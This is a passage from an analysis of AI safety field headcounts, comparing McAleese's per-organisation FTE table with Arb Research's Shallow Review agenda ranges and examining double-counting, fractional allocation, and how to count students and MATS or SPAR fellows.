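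Several smaller categories depend even more on a single entry. Redwood Research has 10 of the 11 FTEs in control. David Krueger's group has just over half of those in reinforcement-learning safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI has another third. Counting the center at 18 FTEs, as one of its researchers reported, instead of McAleese's 10 would raise the category's total from 29 to 37, an increase of more than a quarter.

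LLM safety is the most evenly spread of the larger named categories. OpenAI, its largest entry, has less than a fifth of the total, which is the sum of 14 separate guesses. Six of the 14 groups have exactly 3 FTEs, three have exactly 5 and four have exactly 10 or 15, so McAleese may have used a few standard sizes for groups he knew little about. If those sizes are too high or too low, the errors will add up rather than partly cancel out.

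### Which rankings survive?

The Anthropic example reassigns people at only one organisation. A harsher test is to also divide Google DeepMind's 30 people equally among the seven headings Shah and Farquhar use, and the UK institute's 50 equally among the seven research areas it lists. This requires a few more judgements about where each area belongs. Alignment research at the UK institute and deep alignment at Google DeepMind go under LLM safety. The institute's other areas, apart from control, stay under evaluations, where Google DeepMind's alignment evaluations and frontier safety work also go. Amplified oversight and causal alignment remain miscellaneous.

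If Anthropic's staff are split equally among its four teams, evaluations have about 104 FTEs, LLM safety 103 and interpretability 96. The miscellaneous category has 179 and control has 22. The three largest named directions are within eight FTEs of each other, which is less than the likely error in the figure for the UK institute alone, so McAleese's table is not good evidence that any of the three is larger than the others.

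The count is better evidence that interpretability, LLM safety and evaluations are each larger than any other named direction. Without their largest entries, interpretability still has 82 FTEs, LLM safety 67 and evaluations 50. Reinforcement-learning safety comes next with 29, or 37 with the correction from Berkeley. A smaller direction could be as large as these three only if a large part of the miscellaneous category worked on it. The miscellaneous category also stays in first place, though this mainly reflects how many organisations do not fit under one label.

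Multi-agent alignment, interdisciplinary work and agent foundations are among the smallest categories, each with about ten FTEs (between 8 and 11) at organisations known mainly for that work. Their order means very little, because adding or removing one small group would change it.

Control has 22 FTEs in the stricter test, or about 25 after adding the three people from Arb Research's longer list of Anthropic teams. Both totals are close to the published figures for AI security and reinforcement-learning safety, and at least twice the number in McAleese's table.

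*i think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, adjusts McAleese's table by judgement and arrives at a higher estimate still. It puts control at about 40 of 750 FTEs at established organisations, and work that "broadly looks like alignment" at about 180. Adding fellows, university groups and less established independent researchers brings the figures to about 100 and 300 out of 1,500. The post does not list which entries changed, so the figure of 40 is hard to check, but an increase is reasonable because the one-category rule leaves out many control researchers.

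The post's conclusion depends on this adjustment. Its author argues that the field should have about eight people on alignment for every one on control. The author estimates that the current ratio at established organisations is 4.5 to 1, and so recommends a larger share for alignment. Control has only 1.8% of the FTEs in McAleese's unadjusted table. With that share and the same estimate for alignment, the ratio would be about 13 to 1, and the same argument would favour moving people into control.

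## How many people does each agenda have when agendas are estimated directly?

Estimating the size of each agenda directly avoids the problems caused by McAleese's rule of giving each organisation one label. The main attempt to do this is an annual review that many people call the Shallow Review, by the research consultancy Arb Research. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly known as Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition. The review covers research directions in far more detail than McAleese's table, but most of its staffing figures are wide ranges.

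### How the team compiles the review

The team itself calls its review "shallow". Its members say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects. They spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, twice as long as on the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024; the first two names are forum usernames). With about 70 entries, the 2025 total comes to about 140 hours, less than a month of full-time work for one person. McAleese co-wrote the 2024 edition with four others, so the organisation counts and the agenda counts do not come from entirely separate people.

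Most of the documented effort went into finding papers. According to *Methodology*, the team collected more than 3,000 links, including preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A language model filtered the links and suggested an agenda for each. Because the model made systematic omissions, the team then went through the links by hand and kept 700 to 800.

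The team asked ten friends in the field to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts closest to their work. The team doesn't say how many of the 50 replied. The acknowledgements thank Vanessa Kosoy, Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth, who each work on a small agenda of their own and would know roughly how many people it has.

Neither this nor the comments under the post explain where the FTE figures come from. The team may have relied on its general knowledge of who works where. It does not seem to have scaled the figures from the number of papers it found, since control has 22 listed outputs and at most 50 FTEs, while synthetic data for alignment (training models on examples that other models generate) has 8 outputs and at least 50 FTEs.

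### The 2025 figures

Reverse engineering means working out, part by part, what computation a model performs. Sparse coding means breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Guaranteed-safe AI aims at systems whose outputs are guaranteed to meet a formal specification. Natural abstractions is a theory of how minds learn concepts and when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems.

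The table shows selected figures from Arb Research, with the agendas in ten groups. The team divides "iterative alignment" into six parts but estimates the number of people only for the whole, so the table treats it as one agenda.

| Group | Agendas | Selected estimates (FTEs) | Agendas with no figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and guarding current models | 5 | Iterative alignment, over 500; safeguards, 100+; chain-of-thought monitoring, 10–100; unlearning, 10–50; control, 5–50 | None |
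| Model psychology | 5 | Model values, 30; emergent misalignment, 10–50 | Character training; model specifications |
| Better data | 5 | Synthetic data, 50–150; data filtering, 10–50 | None |
| Goal robustness | 5 | Protecting open-weight models, 10–100; reinforcement-learning safety, 20–70; mild optimisation, 10–50 | Assistance games |
| Interpretability | 14 | Reverse engineering, 100–200; sparse coding, 50–100; lie detectors, 10–50; human inductive biases, 4 | None |
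| Safety by construction | 3 | Guaranteed-safe AI, 10–100; brain-like AI safety, 1–5 | None |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | AI explanations of AIs, 15–30; weak-to-strong generalisation, 2–20 | Debate |
| Theory | 9 | Asymptotic guarantees, 5–10; natural abstractions, 1–10; learning-theoretic agenda, 3 | Agent foundations |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | Tools for aligning multiple AIs, 10–15; aligning to context, 5 | None |
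| Evaluations | 12 | Capability evaluations, 100+; red-teaming, 100+; deception evaluations, 30–80; autonomy evaluations, 10–50 | None |

Of these 69 agendas, 54 have a range, six have a single number, four have only a minimum and five have no figure.

Among the agendas estimated as a range, reverse engineering is the largest. The lower end of its range, 100, is at least as high as the upper end of every other range except the one for synthetic data. All eight theory agendas with a figure have at most 10 FTEs each. Agent foundations and theory are also among the smallest categories in McAleese's table, so the individual theoretical directions are small under both methods.

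The team's list is broader than its stated scope. The team says it leaves out misuse and general tests of capability, but the list includes entries for testing whether models know how to make biological and chemical weapons (10–50 FTEs) and for measuring progress towards human-level AI (also 10–50). A strict count of alignment would probably also exclude the safeguards entry, which covers filters and monitors that block jailbreaks and other harmful uses of a model. That entry has at least twice as many people as the highest estimate for control.

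Other people are missing because they published nothing that year. Conjecture has 10 FTEs in McAleese's table, but Arb Research lists it among organisations without public outputs and gives it no figure. Arb also admits that it mostly misses early-stage work that is hard to write up as a paper. If its staffing estimates depend at all on the papers it found, they are likely to be too low for such work.

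### What a range of 10–100 can tell a reader

Guaranteed-safe AI is estimated to have 10–100 people, which means more than a handful and fewer than several hundred. It is probably larger than natural abstractions, estimated at 1–10, but the ratio between the two could be anything from 1 to 100. The range also doesn't show whether guaranteed-safe AI is larger or smaller than control.

The team gives no best estimate within its range of 10 to 100, and does not say how likely the true figure is to fall inside it. The range's midpoint is 55 by the ordinary average and about 32 by the geometric mean, which suits estimates this rough, but neither should be quoted as the team's view.

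It is also unclear why the range is wide. The team may not know how many people work on the agenda, or it may be unsure whom to count. For example, ten people might work only on chain-of-thought monitoring, while the work of everyone who uses it in other projects might add up to 100 FTEs. Both ends of the range would then be accurate, but under different definitions of who works on the agenda.

The range of 5–50 FTEs for control, for example, is too wide to help choose between the estimates based on McAleese's table, which run from 11 to about 40. Its lower end also looks too low, since McAleese gives Redwood Research alone 10 FTEs, and Redwood is the first organisation in the review's entry for control.

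Many of the ranges look like standard sizes. Of the 54 ranges, ten are exactly 1–10 FTEs and eleven are exactly 10–50. The evidence behind identical ranges can differ greatly. For example, emergent misalignment and mild optimisation both have a range of 10–50. Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in general, has 17 listed outputs and nine named researchers. Mild optimisation, the idea of building AI that aims for a good enough result instead of the best possible one, has four listed outputs and no named researchers. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote three of those four outputs, so it seems unlikely that the agenda has ten full-time people.

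Wide ranges are also nearly useless for measuring growth. The team thinks the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, an agenda would take more than twelve years to grow from 10 FTEs to 100, so it could double or triple and still be in the same range.

### Why small agendas are easier to count

The estimate for the learning-theoretic agenda is 3 FTEs, and its entry names three people. An estimator can list everyone in a group this small, and a member can easily correct the list. A few other small agendas also have a single number, such as 4 FTEs for human inductive biases, the study of links between how people and AI systems learn.

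Even then, a list of names can overstate the effort on an agenda, because not everyone listed works on it full-time all year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed four names and an estimate of 1–10 FTEs for Dovetail Research, an agent foundations group. Alex Altair, who leads the group, corrected the entry in a comment, adding a fifth name but putting the effort at 2 FTEs, averaged over the year. The published range included Altair's figure, but its upper end was five times that figure, and counting the five names would have given more than double.

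Names are much less useful for a large agenda. For safeguards, Arb Research names 15 people but estimates "100+" FTEs. The website's full author lists for the five safeguards outputs include 71 different people, 43 of whom worked on a single paper about classifiers that block jailbreaks.

These 71 people amount to far fewer than 71 FTEs. The 43 include Jan Leike and Amanda Askell, whom the review also lists as heads of two other teams at Anthropic. But engineers who run such filters on a company's products may never appear on a paper. The estimate of more than 100 could well be right, but it depends on counting people who can't be found in the publications.

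### Minimums and missing figures

The review gives only a minimum for four agendas: safeguards, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and iterative alignment. The "100+" for safeguards, for example, could mean 110 people or 400. These four agendas are probably among the largest in the review, so it is impossible to calculate any agenda's share of the field. Adding up the ranges would not give a reliable total either, because the same people can appear under several agendas.

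Some agendas with no figure still have people working on them. The entry for debate has six outputs and lists researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Character training, which shapes a model's personality, has 13 outputs, and the team names OpenAI and Anthropic among those doing it. The team does not explain why it left these figures out. A chart made from its spreadsheet should show them as unknown instead of zero.

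The gap matters most for agent foundations, because people often cite it as neglected. The review lists eight researchers for it, five of whom make up Altair's group. It also has separate entries for natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and tiling agents (the study of how an AI system could modify itself without losing its goals), which others might include in agent foundations. McAleese's estimate of 8 FTEs across three groups is a more useful starting point for this area than anything in the review.

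### Invented papers in one entry

After the 2025 edition came out, a commenter found serious mistakes in the entry for AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team. The entry listed three papers by the company under titles that did not exist, including "Learning Representations of Alignment", though the links led to real work. It also cited a nonexistent critique of the company's approach, with a link that looked like a placeholder from a language model. The commenter, who called the company's papers "our actual outputs", did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

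Arb Research replaced the titles with the ones the commenter supplied and removed the critique. When another reader asked how much of the post AI had written, the team replied that people had written all of it. It pointed to its description of giving language models one simple task at a time, such as extracting details of papers or formatting the final text, and watching the results closely. The team and its reviewers had still missed the invented titles.

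The data shows other signs of errors. Arb Research gave the correct authors for six papers on synthetic data in an earlier version, but the version with the AE Studio correction has the wrong authors for all six. It credits a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Said Boulite, while the entry on that technique credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers. Two interpretability agendas, "pragmatic" and "other", have the same ten names in the same order and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs. Someone probably copied these details from one entry to the other, in which case the two agendas were not estimated separately.

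These mistakes show that even specific details in an entry may have had little checking, though they don't show that a language model produced any of the FTE figures. Readers can check a title or an author by following the link, but the FTE figures have no such link, so readers couldn't tell an invented number from a researched one.

The estimate for AE Studio stayed at 15 FTEs after the correction. The commenter objected to the titles but not to the number, which is weak evidence that the number is about right. The estimates for most other agendas have even less confirmation.

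### Comparison with earlier editions

The series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which aimed to show how the field was dividing its resources so that people could divide them better. The three editions can't be used to tell which agendas have grown, because the team has changed its methods and categories too much.

In the first edition, each piece of work belonged to one cluster, but by 2025 the same work and people could appear under several agendas. An agenda could therefore seem to grow just because the team had started listing people there whom it would previously have listed elsewhere.

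The team has also searched more thoroughly each time. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and the team attributes the increase to both the search and growth in the field. Growth of 20% a year would add only 44% in two years, so most of the fourfold increase probably came from the search. The search may have raised the staffing estimates too.

Capability evaluations are one of the few agendas described similarly in 2023 and 2025. The 2023 estimate was 13 FTEs at ARC Evals (now METR) and about 50 elsewhere. The 2025 estimate is "100+", an increase of more than half. But the 2023 entry also included research on whether models detect that they are being tested, which had its own entry by 2025, with 30–70 FTEs. The increase for the same work was therefore probably larger, but the newer entries overlap, so it is impossible to say by how much.

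Altair's group can't be compared across the two years because the team merged its 2024 entry into agent foundations in 2025, and agent foundations has no figure. The team deliberately changed its method and says it now sorts agendas less by "charisma" and more by type of solution, so entries built around one person may have no direct successor.

The 2025 edition also adds sections for multi-agent work and better data, and entries for character training, model specifications and the geometry of a model's internal representations. The top-level division used to be between control and understanding. The team replaced it with one between black-box methods, which work from a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which examine its internals, so totals for the main groups cannot be compared across editions. The team expects to revise the categories again.

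No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One could still come this year, since technicalities and colleagues published one on 29 December 2024. In the comments on the 2025 edition, a member of the Arb Research team wrote that they were considering a "real-time" version instead of an annual one.

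## How much of the difference between the counts is double-counting?

Arb Research's estimates for separate agendas add up to between 1,142 and 2,872 FTEs, about two to five times the 604 that McAleese counted by organisation in the same year. The gap exists partly because Arb counted some people under several agendas, and partly because it included people McAleese left out. Judging by the names listed for each agenda, double-counting explains about a third of the gap, but the lists are incomplete, and the true share could be well over half.

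### Adding up the ranges

The sum covers 63 agendas. It leaves out the five agendas with no figure and iterative alignment, whose figure of more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" is the roughest in the review. For safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming, it treats "100+" as exactly 100.

| Group | Agendas with a figure | Sum of low ends | Sum of high ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding current models | 4 | 125 | 300 |
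| Model psychology | 3 | 45 | 100 |
| Better data | 5 | 86 | 280 |
| Goal robustness | 4 | 55 | 235 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 384 | 934 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 12 | 115 |
| Make AI solve it | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Theory | 8 | 14 | 73 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 40 | 65 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 361 | 690 |
| Total | 63 | 1,142 | 2,872 |

The higher total could be too low, because "100+" has no upper limit. If it meant 200 for each of the three agendas, the total would be 3,172. Adding 500 for iterative alignment to the original totals instead would give a range of 1,642 to 3,372. The 500 may also be too low, since Gavin Leech estimated about 1,000 FTEs for much the same work in the 2023 edition.

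### How uncertain is the total?

The ends of the range, 1,142 and 2,872, are the totals if every estimate is at its low end or every estimate is at its high end. If the errors were independent, either total would be very unlikely, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out.

The midpoints of the ranges and the single figures add up to 2,007. Adding the half-widths of the ranges gives a margin of 865 either way. If the errors are independent, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, which gives a margin of 151 and a total of about 1,860 to 2,160.

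That margin is much too narrow, because the errors are probably not independent. One small team made all the estimates, and if it was too generous about who works on an agenda, most of the figures will be too high. With 54 ranges, even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of errors doubles the margin to about 310, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 620. Double-counting is also a shared error, since it can only raise the total.

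The choice of midpoint also shifts the estimate for every range in the same direction. Using geometric means instead of ordinary midpoints lowers the total from 2,007 to about 1,710, a change about twice as large as the supposed margin of 151. The geometric mean is better suited to ranges as wide as 10–100, so 1,710 is a reasonable central figure, but the full range describes the uncertainty more accurately than any narrow band around that figure.

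### The same directions under both methods

The table compares the directions that both counts list under similar names. McAleese's theory figure combines his theory and agent foundations categories, while Arb Research has no estimate for agent foundations.

| Direction | McAleese's FTEs | Arb Research's FTEs | Agendas added up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934 | 14 | 3.1–7.7 |
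| Evaluations | 100 | 361–690 | 12 | 3.6–6.9 |
| Theory | 12 | 14–73 | 8 | 1.2–6.1 |
| Multi-agent work | 11 | 40–65 | 6 | 3.6–5.9 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 20–70 | 1 | 0.7–2.4 |
| Control | 11 | 5–50 | 1 | 0.5–4.5 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | 10–100 | 1 | 2.5–25 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 1 | 10–100 | 1 | 10–100 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1 | 1–5 | 1 | 1–5 |

McAleese's figure falls inside the review's range for control, reinforcement-learning safety and brain-like AI, though the agreement on control is weak because a figure four times as large would also fit. The review treats each of these three as a single agenda. McAleese's figure does not fall inside the range for any of the four directions that the review divides into several agendas. We would expect this pattern if many people work on several neighbouring agendas and Arb Research counts them in each.

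The other two single agendas are exceptions, mainly because McAleese puts each organisation in only one category. For guaranteed-safe AI, Arb Research names the British research funder ARIA, the non-profit LawZero and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. McAleese lists all three, but puts LawZero's 10 FTEs under miscellaneous research and the 5 in Tegmark's group under interpretability. Only ARIA, with one FTE, is in his category for provably safe AI.

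The one-category rule cannot explain the gap in the two largest directions, interpretability and evaluations. Even if all 190 people in McAleese's miscellaneous category worked on interpretability, his count for it would be 312, still below Arb Research's low end of 384. If they all worked on evaluations instead, his count for that would be 290, below Arb's low end of 361. Arb's two low ends add up to 745 FTEs, more than McAleese's total for the whole technical field.

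### What double-counting alone would require

A simple identity connects the sum over agendas to the number of people behind it. Let S be the sum of the agenda estimates, N the number of distinct FTEs they cover, and k the average number of agendas under which each FTE is counted in full. Someone working full time who is counted under three agendas adds 3 to S but only 1 to N. Adding this up over everyone gives

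S = N × k.

The average is weighted by working time, so a half-time researcher counts half as much towards k as a full-time one. If the estimators had already split everyone's time between agendas, k would be 1 and there would be no double-counting. Arb Research doesn't say whether it split people's time this way.

If both counts cover exactly the same people, N is 604 and k must be between 1.9 and 4.8. The average researcher would then have to be counted in full under about two to five agendas.

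If the agenda count also covers more people, less double-counting is needed. Dividing both sides of the identity by 604 separates the two causes:

S / 604 = (N / 604) × k.

The first factor on the right measures how much wider the agenda count's coverage is, and the second measures how many times it counts each person. The sums alone don't determine either factor, because many combinations of the two fit the same sums.

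| Average number of agendas per FTE (k) | Distinct FTEs (N) | Coverage compared with McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,142–2,872 | 1.9–4.8 times |
| 1.25 | 914–2,298 | 1.5–3.8 times |
| 2 | 571–1,436 | 0.9–2.4 times |
| 3 | 381–957 | 0.6–1.6 times |

The low end, 1,142, is fairly easy to reconcile with the organisation count. Correcting McAleese's total for organisations he probably missed gives about 740 to 920 FTEs, and dividing 1,142 by a k of 1.25 gives about 914. The high end, 2,872, is much harder to explain, because k would have to be more than 3 to bring it down to 920.

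### How often do the same names recur?

The review offers some evidence on k, because most of its entries include a list called "some names". Excluding organisations, 363 different people appear a total of 454 times in the lists for the 63 agendas, an average of 1.25 agendas per person.

| Agendas under which a person is named | People |
|---|---|
| 1 | 294 |
| 2 | 52 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |

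About four in five people appear only once. Two people, Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, have five entries each. Nanda's are all in interpretability, while Casper's range from unlearning to tests for knowledge about biological and chemical weapons.

The overlap is heaviest in multi-agent work, where 44 entries refer to only 27 people. The agenda for theory about aligning multiple AIs has an estimate of 10 FTEs and names 13 people. Twelve of them also appear under the agenda for tools (10–15 FTEs) or the one called "Aligning what?" (5–10 FTEs). The three estimates total 25–35 FTEs, but the agendas name only 15 people and a few organisations. The lists may well leave out other people, but adding the estimates almost certainly counts some people's time twice.

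The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have identical names and estimates, so they may also describe the same people. If they do, the total should be 30 to 60 lower, at 1,112 to 2,812, and merging the two lists would lower the average from 1.25 to 1.22. But if the match is a copying mistake, we can't tell from the lists who works on both.

Interpretability as a whole has 125 entries for 102 people, an average of 1.23 per person, and evaluations has 94 entries for 85 people, an average of 1.11. Applying the identity to each family leaves 313 to 762 distinct FTEs in interpretability and 326 to 624 in evaluations. Both ranges are still more than two and a half times McAleese's figures, so the overlap visible in the names is far too small to explain the gap.

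### Why the name lists are a biased sample

The lists probably overrepresent well-known researchers, who tend to lead teams, advise students and put their names to papers in several areas. A junior researcher who spends all year on one project is less likely to be listed. This bias makes the average number of agendas per researcher look too high.

Being listed under an agenda is also weak evidence of how much time someone spends on it. The list shared by the two interpretability agendas includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Each wrote one of the outputs in the "other" entry, but neither is likely to account for much of its 30–60 FTEs.

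Incomplete lists, by contrast, lead to an underestimate of double-counting. A person who works on two agendas shows up as a repeat only if both lists include them. The lists have 454 entries, about one for every four FTEs in the central estimate of 1,710, so they could miss most of the overlap.

Suppose that everyone works on exactly two agendas and each agenda's list names a random quarter of the people working on it. The chance that a given person appears at least once is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. The average person has 0.5 entries, so those who appear have an average of 0.5 / 0.44, or about 1.14, entries each. If everyone works on three agendas, the same calculation gives 1.30. Under these assumptions, the observed average of 1.25 would mean that people work on between two and three agendas each.

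The answer depends heavily on k. The gap between the central estimate and McAleese's total is about 1,100 FTEs. If k is 1.25, removing the double-counting reduces that gap by about 340 FTEs (31%). If k is 2, it reduces the gap by 855 (77%), and if k is 3, there would be fewer distinct FTEs than McAleese counted. The names weren't chosen at random, so the higher values of k are not estimates, but they show that the average could be above 1.25.

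### The wider inclusion rule

Looking at agendas one at a time gives better evidence that double-counting doesn't explain the whole difference. Adding several agendas together can count the same person twice, but the estimate for a single agenda should count each person only once. If that estimate is higher than the total for the relevant organisations in McAleese's table, either the two counts include different people or one of the figures is wrong.

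For example, Arb Research estimates that more than 100 FTEs work on safeguards, with funding from "most of the big labs". McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, across all kinds of safety work. Some people who build safeguards work at universities or smaller companies, but the agenda count very likely includes company staff whom McAleese's rule excludes.

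The work on better data also shows little sign of double-counting. It has 86 to 280 FTEs in the agenda count, while McAleese has no such category. Two of its five agendas, synthetic data and the quality of human feedback, account for 70 to 200 of those FTEs. None of the 12 people named under these two agendas appears under any other. The lists are too short to rule out overlap, but they give no reason to think that overlap explains the size of these agendas. Arb Research describes the two agendas' funders as large AI companies and "various academic groups", and McAleese would have missed academics outside the groups he lists.

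The review's search has also become broader over time. In 2023, Gavin Leech wrote that he had not sought out the "notable amount" of work by academics and ordinary labs who did not describe it as alignment. For the next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the team went through conferences and preprints to find work that does not appear on the field's forums.

The 2023 figures for interpretability show how much these choices can matter. Six entries with a figure, including two on how models learn, add up to about 123 FTEs. Growth of 20% a year would have raised this to about 177 by 2025, but the low ends of the 2025 ranges add up to 384. At least half of the 2025 sum must therefore come from something else, such as overlap between the agendas, a wider search, or a few 2023 entries without a figure. Leech admitted that even the 2023 categories had "substantial overlap".

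Both causes therefore contribute to the difference between the counts. The sum of the agenda estimates is not the number of distinct people, and McAleese's 604 is not that sum with the double-counting removed.

### What fractional allocation would change

An example with five invented researchers shows how fractional allocation differs from counting each person in full. Daniel works on safety half time, and the other four work on it full time.

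| Researcher | Safety FTE | Interpretability | Control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Daniel | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ewa | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total with time split | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Total with everyone counted in full | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Counting everyone in full gives 8.0 FTEs, although the group has only 4.5. The ratio, 1.78, is the k in the identity. Dividing each of the three agendas' counts by 1.78 overstates control, at 1.4 FTEs instead of the true 0.95, and understates interpretability and evaluations.

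Dividing every range in the review by 1.25 would give a better total but not necessarily better shares, because double-counting inflates some agendas more than others. In the example, nobody works mainly on control. Ben and Daniel each give it half of their safety time and Chloe gives it a fifth, so counting people in full raises its count by a factor of 2.6. The counts for interpretability and evaluations, which each have a full-time specialist, rise by a factor of only about 1.5.

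An organisation count with one label per entry instead undercounts work that people do alongside something else. The true figure for a direction such as control may therefore lie between the two counts.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by authors at five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used fractional allocation to divide credit for each paper between institutions, giving every author equal weight regardless of author order. For example, if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper.

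Each author also gets only one affiliation, so that no one's share goes to two institutions. When an author lists several, Strauss and colleagues choose one of the eleven institutions in their study if any is listed, and otherwise the first one. This rule favours the eleven, because an author who also works elsewhere counts entirely towards them.

Splitting the credit reduces the total from 1,178 papers to 693. The universities' count falls from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255. The first total is 1.7 times the second, but double-counting explains only part of the difference, because splitting also removes the credit that belongs to co-authors at institutions outside the study.

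The same method could divide researchers between agendas. Someone with three interpretability papers and one control paper in a year would count as 0.75 of a researcher in interpretability and 0.25 in control. This would require a complete list of papers, with an agenda for each, and a way to recognise the same author under different names. For example, Arb Research's lists include both "Steve Byrnes" and "Steven Byrnes", and give David Dalrymple's full name in one entry and only his nickname, davidad, in another.

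Papers are still a poor measure of time, because one may take a month and another a year, and work that a company keeps private would not count at all. Dividing people's time properly would require a survey that asks researchers what share of the year they spent on safety and how they split it between a fixed list of agendas. The survey would also need to count each person only once, even if both a training programme and the group hosting them list them.

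## How should students, fellows and part-time researchers be counted?

About a third of the technical total in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* comes from entries that consist largely of students, fellows, volunteers or visiting researchers. Among the organisations still active, 20 such entries account for 213 of the 604 FTEs.

| Kind of entry | Entries and FTEs | Total | Share of 604 |
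|---|---|---|---|
| Training programmes and shared workplaces | Apart Research 30, MATS 20, Constellation 18, London Initiative for Safe AI 10, PIBBSS 5 | 83 | 14% |
| Student team | AI Safety Student Team at Harvard 5 | 5 | 1% |
| University centres | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 | 30 | 5% |
| Groups led by one professor | David Krueger 15, David Bau 12, Dylan Hadfield-Menell 10, Sharon Li 10, Yaodong Yang 10, Jacob Steinhardt 9, Vincent Conitzer 8, Max Tegmark 5, Dawn Song 5, He He 4, Scott Niekum 4, Shi Feng 3 | 95 | 16% |
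| Total | 20 entries | 213 | 35% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 35% because of rounding. Constellation, in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provide offices for researchers from other organisations and programmes. The 213 FTEs also include professors, postdocs and permanent staff. McAleese gives no breakdown, so 213 is an upper limit on the number of student and fellow FTEs in these entries.

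These entries make up a large part of some research directions and none of others.

| McAleese's category | FTEs | FTEs in the 20 entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 112 | 59% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 17 | 14% |
| LLM safety | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 5 | 50% |
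| Evaluations, control and all others | 160 | 0 | 0% |

Leaving out all 20 entries would cut the count for LLM safety from 82 FTEs to 40, but would lower interpretability only to 105 and leave evaluations at 100. The count for reinforcement-learning safety would fall to zero. Students and fellows may work on evaluations or control despite the zero in the last row, because the training programmes count as miscellaneous.

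### The two rows for Apart Research

The largest of these entries is Apart Research, which had duplicate rows in the first version of the table, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40. A reader noticed this and asked whether the two rows separated the core team from volunteers in its hackathons. McAleese replied that he was "pretty sure that's just a mistake". The remaining row now has 30 FTEs, a figure his reply doesn't explain.

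The reader's distinction would have been useful, because hackathon participants contribute very little time each. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of training programmes, lists one of Apart's hackathons in November 2026 as running for three days. Three days of a 230-day working year is 0.013 FTE, so about 77 participants make one FTE. If Apart had a core team of 10 and the other 20 FTEs were volunteers at events of this length, it would need more than 1,500 participants a year.

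### How to convert a fellowship into FTEs

The conversion multiplies the number of participants by the time each one gives, then divides by a full working year:

FTEs = participants × weeks × share of full-time hours ÷ working weeks in a year.

The examples below assume a 40-hour week and 46 working weeks a year, which allows six weeks for holidays. Dividing by 52 weeks instead would lower the results by about an eighth.

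MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows in a 10-week research phase. At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 21 FTEs (98 × 10 ÷ 46), close to the 20 in McAleese's table. The match may be a coincidence, since he did not base his figure on programme hours.

The next summer's programme was larger. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and an expected commitment of 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, which makes about 31 FTEs. Elsewhere, MATS describes the main programme as lasting 10 to 12 weeks, and at 10 weeks the total would be 26 FTEs. MATS occasionally lets a strong candidate work 20 hours a week, which lowers the total by only 0.13 FTE per person.

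However, one cohort is no longer a good measure of a year at MATS, because the program began moving from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. Three cohorts the size of the summer 2026 cohort would amount to 78–94 FTEs, not counting anyone who stays on afterwards.

Many fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months. When it announced its autumn programme, MATS said that more than 80% of fellows receive an extension. MATS's *Autumn 2026* makes the weaker claim that roughly 80% of those who *applied* for an extension in recent cohorts received one. For a cohort of 120, the first claim implies at least 96 people and 48–96 FTEs. If only half the fellows apply, the second implies 48 people and 24–48 FTEs. The extensions may therefore involve more research time than the summer programme itself, although some of it falls in the following calendar year.

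SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, has many more participants, but each commits much less time. It pairs aspiring researchers with mentors remotely. Its spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May, about 13 weeks, and SPAR said projects typically take 5–20 hours a week. Later in the year Kairos, which runs SPAR, expected to accept "well over 500 mentees" in a single round. If the length and hours stayed the same, 500 mentees would equal 18 FTEs at 5 hours a week and 71 at 20 hours.

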